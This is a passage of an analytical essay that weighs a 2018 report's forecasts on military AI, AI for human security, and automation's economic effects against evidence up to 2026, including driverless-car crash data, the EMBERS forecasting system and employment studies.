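Her forecast about leasing has largely come true, though she named the wrong companies. In December 2024 the defence firm Anduril announced it would work with OpenAI on systems to detect and respond to airborne threats. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI cut off a man's access after he connected ChatGPT to a gun that responded to spoken commands. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model during the 2026 war with Iran.

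Cummings worried that dependence would weaken armies, but she did not discuss what would happen if a supplier set conditions. Early in 2026, Anthropic demanded assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to the student newspaper Washington Square News, the government usually reserves that term for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. By May, Good Morning America was calling Anthropic the Pentagon's "former partner".

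Some evidence also supports the forecast of unsafe systems. Cummings cites a 2025 Reuters report on a US Army memo that rated a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir "very high risk". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and The Nation reports that his department is trying to remove nearly all the controls that usually apply to new technology. However, this is a political choice that a shortage of engineers does not explain.

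### Targeting in Ukraine and Iran

In 2018 Cummings thought it would be "several years" before anyone could let a drone decide whether a target met the criteria for an attack. In Ukraine, both sides have since used drones that lock on to a target and fly the last stretch without a radio link, so jamming cannot stop them. A person generally chooses the target first. Such a drone is autonomous by Cummings's definition, because it has to estimate from images where the target is, but not by the Pentagon's. It is hard to establish how often drones have picked their own targets, because armies do not share such information, as Cummings (2026) complains in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She also maintains in that paper that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules.

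Maven presents a different problem because officers still make the decision. "There's no AI running around on its own," Cummings told the Associated Press in 2023, in a remark reposted by her current employer, George Mason University. That was still formally true in the war with Iran. But Responsible Statecraft reports that American forces using AI targeting tools struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Many teams were presumably working at once, so this does not show how long anyone spent on each target. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

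One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

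If the intelligence was out of date, the ladder does little to explain the strike, since a human expert with the same old file might also have approved it. The passage on the "world model" in Cummings's chapter fits better. She writes that an autonomous system depends on this picture of its surroundings, which it builds from its sensors, and that the picture has to be accurate and current. An officer reading a list of targets also needs accurate, current information. Cummings has also warned for years about automation bias, in which operators under time pressure follow a computer's advice without question, but nobody has yet shown publicly that this happened at Minab.

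### What driverless taxis can teach armies

In her chapter, Cummings wrote that industry was "on the verge of" selling driverless cars and that the average American would probably have one before soldiers did. Americans can now take driverless taxis in several cities, but the US military had no autonomous ground vehicles in service as of her 2025 paper. Cummings served as senior safety adviser to the US road safety regulator before moving to George Mason. She has become more sceptical since writing the chapter, and now argues that no company operates a true self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote human staff.

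Her 2026 paper uses these cars as a guide to how AI weapons might fail, since companies must report crashes and armies need not. She sorts the crashes of 2023 in California into four groups:

- In 50 per cent, the car may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and the vehicle behind ran into it.
- In 33 per cent, it handled someone else's unexpected action badly.
- In 10 per cent, it missed something that was there.
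- In 7 per cent, it sensed the scene correctly but made a bad plan.

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two smaller groups, and the others emerged on real roads. In one case, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, lost track of her once she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cummings concludes that armies cannot rely on simulation and need physical test ranges.

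This is a good argument for testing, but the figures are shares of crashes, so they cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. The largest share is also uncertain, because Cummings's 2025 paper has only twice as many crashes from false detections as from missed ones, which would be about 20 per cent. She also goes too far in saying that any claim that AI drives better than humans must be false because humans assist it. A car that occasionally gets help from a remote operator could still be safer than an ordinary driver.

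Cummings thinks remote help would not work for most weapons because they move too fast for anyone to supervise. She wants "human certification" instead, meaning that people thoroughly test a system before it goes into battle. The idea goes back to her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which treats the question as one that control engineers face every day, namely how to divide jobs between the machine and the person.

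### Can states ban them?

Cummings doubts that a ban would be practical, because the system that guides a missile from a drone will be "strikingly similar" to the one that guides a parcel to a doorstep, so banning one could affect the other. It is also unclear whether the "weapon" is the missile or the drone that carries it.

Bryce and Parakilas are more open to a ban, even though people disagree about what it should cover. Their reason is partly tactical, since the public might finally discuss AI's other uses if states settled whether a robot may take a life. They accept Cummings's point that private firms would probably develop the technology anyway.

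A fairly simple answer to the parcel argument is that a treaty can forbid one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use chlorine as a weapon, but water companies still disinfect with it. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, and surgeons and builders can still use other lasers. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve each attack would not affect delivery companies.

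Cummings could make a stronger objection, that such a rule would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for permission and one that does not may differ only in their software, which an army could change overnight. In her 2026 paper she points instead to the countries that stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That is a fair warning that some countries might not join a ban, but it has nothing to do with parcels, since landmines have no civilian use.

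In her 2025 paper, Cummings herself called on governments to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, or make things up. Generative AI is a largely civilian technology, so she evidently accepts that a ban can apply to one use of such a technology. Two months later, in the 2026 paper, she again called a ban on AI in weapons impractical. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns only one kind of AI, but her proposal for generative AI contradicts the parcel argument.

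Her case against generative AI relies heavily on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one test, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 per cent of attempts. Her claim that such systems cannot reliably do mathematics is out of date, as they now solve research problems. Her concern about weapons does not depend on that claim, because an operator may have only seconds to check a target, whereas mathematicians can take their time to check a proof. The paper includes a disclosure that Cummings was advising Palantir's privacy and civil liberties committee when the conference accepted it. Palantir sells military AI, so the proposal does not seem to favour the company.

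The debate in Washington is now about how autonomous weapons are used. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 that would require a human to decide when and how to launch them. In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include limits in its annual defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. President Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026), but his assurance does not bind future presidents.

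The UN talks that Bryce and Parakilas mentioned in 2018 have moved slowly. In 2023 states told their group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement in time for a 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In mid-October 2026 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that after a decade of discussion lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

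## Heather Roff and Kenneth Cukier on who gains from AI

Heather Roff and Kenneth Cukier wrote the two chapters of the report by Cummings and colleagues that deal mainly with civilian life. Roff thinks AI could help protect people from hunger, disease and violence, so long as everyone has access to it. Cukier expects AI to make the world richer but not more equal.

### Human security and its critics

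Policymakers took up the idea of human security after the Cold War, when they worried less about invasions and more about violence inside countries. In 1994 the UN's *Human Development Report* divided it into seven elements:

- economic: not living in poverty
- food: being able to get enough to eat
- health: medical care, and defences against disease
- environmental: surroundings that nobody has polluted or stripped of resources
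- personal: safety from bodily harm, whether the cause is torture, war or a road accident
- community: the continued existence of ethnic groups and traditional cultures
- political: civil and political rights

Roland Paris, a political scientist, objected in 2001 that it is hard to say what, if anything, this definition of human security excludes. It gives an official who has to protect all seven kinds of security no reason to pay for a vaccine before a road crossing. Roff mostly sets the objection aside, because she thinks a vague definition harms human security less than organisations that cannot see a crisis coming or work together once it arrives. But she runs into the same problem later in her chapter, when she says that if all human rights are of equal value, trade-offs between them "are not easily resolved".

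Roff names three obstacles: organisations do not know about threats in advance, they cannot plan a good response, and the people on the spot lack the means to act. On the first, she distinguishes data from knowledge. Data are separate facts that mean nothing without context, such as the price of maize in one market town. Knowing that the price has doubled because a militia closed the road is knowledge, and an aid agency can act on it. Machines sort data well, but people are still far better at knowledge.

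### What EMBERS got right 94 per cent of the time

Roff's main example of a machine that helps with knowledge is EMBERS, a forecasting system from Virginia Tech. It reads tweets, news, food prices and restaurant bookings, and emails warnings to analysts. She reports that it forecasts key events up to eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy, far better than political scientists can forecast war.

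A flyer from the project, EMBERS, confirms the 94 per cent but lists it as "precision", the share of warnings that matched an event, which is a narrower measure than accuracy. Only 65 per cent of events had a warning (the system's recall), so it missed about a third. The eight days were the average lead time (7.54 days), not the maximum.

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) focuses on protests, strikes and similar events in ten Latin American countries. An outside organisation, MITRE, scored the warnings against newspaper reports. A year after the 94 per cent result, precision was 87 per cent and recall 79 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, and the team could tune the system to send more warnings or fewer.

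A match could also be fairly loose. EMBERS warned of a protest about jobs and wages in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March 2013, and the scorers matched this with a protest about housing two days earlier in a town about 85 kilometres away. The match scored 3.09 out of 4, close to the average of 3.1 for the period of the 94 per cent result. A warning with this level of accuracy would help an analyst who follows a whole region, but not someone deciding which streets to avoid.

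It is more informative to compare EMBERS with a basic model that Muthiah and colleagues built, which projected that events would continue at the rate of the previous three months. In 2013 EMBERS made almost twice as many perfect forecasts as this model, and it was much better at predicting unusually large waves of protest.

Much of this success came from reading announcements of planned protests. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68 per cent of the warnings came from the part of EMBERS that looks for calls to gather at a certain place and time. The protests began over a rise in bus fares, and EMBERS missed their start.

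EMBERS's other failures illustrate Roff's distinction. Mexican protesters chose 1 December 2014 because their president had taken office on that date two years earlier, and they used the tag #1DMx. EMBERS had the tag in its data but did not recognise it as a date. In March 2015 it failed to predict how large a new wave of Brazilian protests would be. The team had recently changed the software that reads dates and translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese, and the new version could not parse "catorze dias" (fourteen days).

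Roff's comparison with forecasts of war does not work because the published results mainly concern protests. It is also unclear whether a protest threatens human security. For people with a grievance, protesting may be a way to defend their political security, which the UN lists as part of human security. Muthiah and colleagues admit that governments of any kind could abuse such a system, though they hope some would use it to deal with complaints early.

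### Warnings without money

Roff's example of planning is UN peacekeeping. A credible mission takes six to 12 months to plan and deploy. Algorithms can already choose depots, routes and supply quantities in an emergency, and Roff sees "no ostensible reason" why AI could not do most of the work of the UN department that supports missions.

Roff's own explanation of the delay gives reason to doubt that AI would shorten it. She blames a budget that does not grow and the UN's procedure, which requires consultations, field assessments and a Security Council resolution before detailed planning begins. Software that draws up a supply schedule in an hour will not make the Security Council vote sooner. Roff has a better idea in a footnote, where she suggests that staff could draft plans before the vote, since many emergencies happen in conflicts that have lasted for years. AI would presumably make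 it easier to keep those drafts up to date.

By 2026, humanitarian agencies had better forecasts of war. VIEWS, a machine-learning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, predicts deaths in conflicts up to three years ahead. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) reports that it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Wars tend to continue, so someone who copied the previous year's list might do nearly as well. VIEWS' forecast of the ten deadliest countries in 2026 did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked that February.

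The Danish Refugee Council's use of AI closely fits Roff's distinction. A model picks out districts where it predicts an unusually large rise in the number of people fleeing. Residents then report the signs they know, such as closed markets or more armed men on the roads. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, written by aid workers, describes the scheme. It also counts 262 active plans in 2025 for acting before a disaster strikes, only a small fraction of which dealt with conflict. It says that agencies already have plenty of warnings but lack money and agreement in advance on what to do.

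The recent history of FEWS NET, the US government's famine monitor, supports them. The Trump administration shut it down in 2025 and later reopened it, and in 2026 it temporarily stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). In November, sources told Reuters that more than half of FEWS NET's field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year (*US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff*, 2026). State Department officials say they do not intend to close it.

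Charities still find uses for AI. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* mentions 20 projects. But aid is falling, and the lack of means to respond now looks like the most serious of Roff's three obstacles and is the one AI does least to address.

### Roff's conditions

Roff does not assume that AI will help the people who need it. She cites an American algorithm that courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It wrongly rated black defendants as more dangerous. She also discusses the UN refugee agency's fingerprinting of people who receive aid. One refugee from Myanmar said of the scanner, "I don't know what it is for". The agency wants to reduce fraud, but a government could use the same records to find and persecute refugees.

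She therefore wants AI for human security to be open source, fair and accountable. Policymakers should know what data a system uses, what its developers assumed and how they worked. To test fairness, she suggests the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an arrangement should give the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society.

Rawls's principle is demanding because it requires comparing a technology with the alternatives. Roff is enthusiastic about medical tests that run on mobile phones, which could reach millions of people far from a hospital. But a rural clinic with one shared phone might do more for the very poorest than an app for everyone who owns one, and the principle would then favour the clinic. Similarly, an agency considering fingerprinting has to ask whether refugees would do better with it than with some other way of preventing fraud. Roff notes the economist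 Amartya Sen's objection that the principle pays too little attention to what different people need.

Her demand for openness conflicts with her concern about abuse. If anyone can run a system that forecasts protests, an interior ministry can run it too. She asks for data to be shared as widely as possible and protected as much as possible, but does not explain how to do both.

The record on access is mixed in 2026. VIEWS is publicly available (PRIO, *VIEWS*), but Naik (2026), in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*, reports that natural-disaster modelers are now adapting their methods to predict wars for investors. Roff named OpenAI as one attempt to make AI open to all, but OpenAI now sells access to its strongest models instead of publishing them. The best models that anyone can download come from China and are some months behind. Developers of such models usually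 publish the finished network but not the training data, so a ministry can run one without learning most of what Roff wanted policymakers to know.

### 47 per cent, 9 per cent or 5 per cent

Cukier's chapter moves from the promise of AI to the fear of mass unemployment. He traces that fear to a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were susceptible to automation over several decades. A 2016 OECD study put the average share at 9 per cent across 21 mostly rich countries. That year the consultancy McKinsey found that machines could take over fewer than 5 per cent of jobs entirely.

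These figures differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations. If they rated bookkeeping as highly automatable, every bookkeeper counted as at risk. The OECD's researchers looked at the tasks within each job, and many jobs in a "risky" occupation include tasks a machine cannot do, such as calming an angry client.

McKinsey examined over 2,000 activities in 800 occupations and found that existing technology could automate about half of the activities. The share can be very different when counting whole jobs instead. If a machine could do half the work in each of ten equal-sized occupations, half of all activities would be automatable, but no job would be fully automatable. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment.

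Cukier prefers the lower estimates and points out that Frey and Osborne's most vulnerable occupations included models, baristas and manicurists, whose customers may want a human being. But people can lose work even if their occupation doesn't disappear. If software does half the work of ten paralegals, the firm may keep only five.

Automation's effect on the number of jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, which means production grew more than fiftyfold. It grew because people who had owned one set of clothes bought several and hung curtains in their windows. Demand for legal advice or accounts might not grow nearly as much.

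### The welder's wage

Cukier then compares the hourly cost of human and robot welders in an American car factory. A human costs about $25, including benefits, and a robot about $8, including installation, maintenance and depreciation. The Boston Consulting Group expected the robot's cost to fall to $2 by 2030. Cukier thinks even this is conservative and suggests 80 cents, based on the history of computer prices.

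That comparison is doubtful, because a welding robot is mostly motors and steel, which do not get cheaper as fast as chips. It also hardly matters for the American welder, because at $8 an hour the robot already saves the factory $17, and a fall to $2 would save only another $6. If cost were all that counted, factories would already have replaced their welders. Those who remain presumably do work that robots can't yet do, or can't do without an expensive redesign of the factory.

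The welder could in theory keep the job by accepting $8 an hour. This is why Cukier thinks wages are a more certain problem than unemployment. He quotes Jason Furman, an economic adviser to President Obama, who worried that people would keep their jobs only by working for less.

Cukier cites a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. In the 2017 version that he used, each additional robot per thousand workers eliminated 6.2 jobs and lowered wages in the area by about 0.7 per cent. The national effect was smaller because other places gained jobs. In the version published in 2020, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work nationally by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. These effects are modest, but they come from machines that do a few physical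 tasks, and the effects of software may differ.

The welding robot matters more for poor countries. Japan, and later South Korea and Taiwan, grew rich by exporting cheap goods, learning from the work and moving on to more valuable products. A factory worker abroad who costs $4 an hour is cheaper than an $8 robot but not a $2 one. If Boston Consulting is right, the fall in price that makes little difference in Detroit could stop poor countries from starting out with cheap exports. Cukier adds that migrants might send less money home if robots replaced them on building sites and farms.

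Cukier gives the economist Tyler Cowen's more hopeful answer, that poor countries could use robots to make goods for their own people. A country that once made screens for export might make cheap televisions, and its people might find work making programmes for them. Cukier reasonably cautions that export factories needed roads and schools, which helped everybody, whereas a few owners of robots may not need them.

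### Jobs and productivity since 2025

AI seems to have first affected young workers in occupations such as software engineering and customer service, rather than the drivers and welders in Cukier's examples. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in these and the other occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were largest where AI does the work instead of helping a person to do it.

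Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in unemployment since late 2022, especially among the young. People in occupations exposed to AI were not losing their jobs faster, but took longer to find new ones. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

However, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The results are compatible, since a graduate who cannot get a programming job may take another kind. The effect may also be too small to show up in a general survey.

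So far, this evidence supports Cukier's doubts about a "jobs apocalypse". It gives less support to his expectation about wages, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

There is less evidence of the promised boom. Cukier lists several forecasts of AI's value, including one from Bank of America Merrill Lynch in 2015 that robots and AI would have an annual "impact value" of $14 trillion to $33 trillion within ten years. The higher figure exceeds the annual output of the United States. The ten years have passed, but in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

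Cukier warned that the gains would be hard to measure. If someone uses a free translation program instead of paying a translator, that person is better off but GDP falls. This problem explains less about the survey, because companies can measure their own profits, although competition may have passed some of the savings on to customers.

### Two suppliers

Cukier thinks there is a good chance that AI will leave the economic balance of power between countries largely unchanged, provided that they adopt it at roughly the same pace, as they did with mobile phones. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of a Chinese venture capital firm, predicted in 2017 that the United States and China would lead AI so completely that every other nation would become an "economic dependent" of one or the other. Cukier calls this prediction "overly cynical".

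Cukier and Lee are partly talking about different things, so Cukier could be right about the use of AI and Lee about its supply. Africans took up mobile phones quickly without making many of them, and a country can likewise use AI as much as everyone else and still depend on foreign suppliers.

Lee was mostly right about supply. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, first and second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). China is strongest in models that anyone can download, but is far behind in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Cukier expected Africa and Latin America to lag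 because they lacked data and algorithms, and did not mention chips.

A phone also keeps working after its maker loses interest in the buyer, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A government that has downloaded a Chinese model does not face that risk, but it still needs chips to run the model and will probably look to China for the next version.

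Dependence may not make a country poorer. Cukier expects developing countries to remain behind the West but to live better than before, as they did after earlier inventions, and cheap translation or medical advice could easily have that effect. Roff would not consider this enough. By her test, it matters whether the poorest gain as much as they could under some other arrangement, and a lasting gap needs a justification.

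Cukier's remedies would not close the gap between countries. He discusses education, benefits that follow people between jobs, a basic income, and tax breaks for companies with many shareholders, all of which a government would provide for its own population. They might help a welder in Detroit, but not a foreign worker whose factory never opens. Roff sets a standard that applies across borders, but she doesn't say who should pay to meet it. Bryce and Parakilas took up that question in their recommendation on humanitarian funding.
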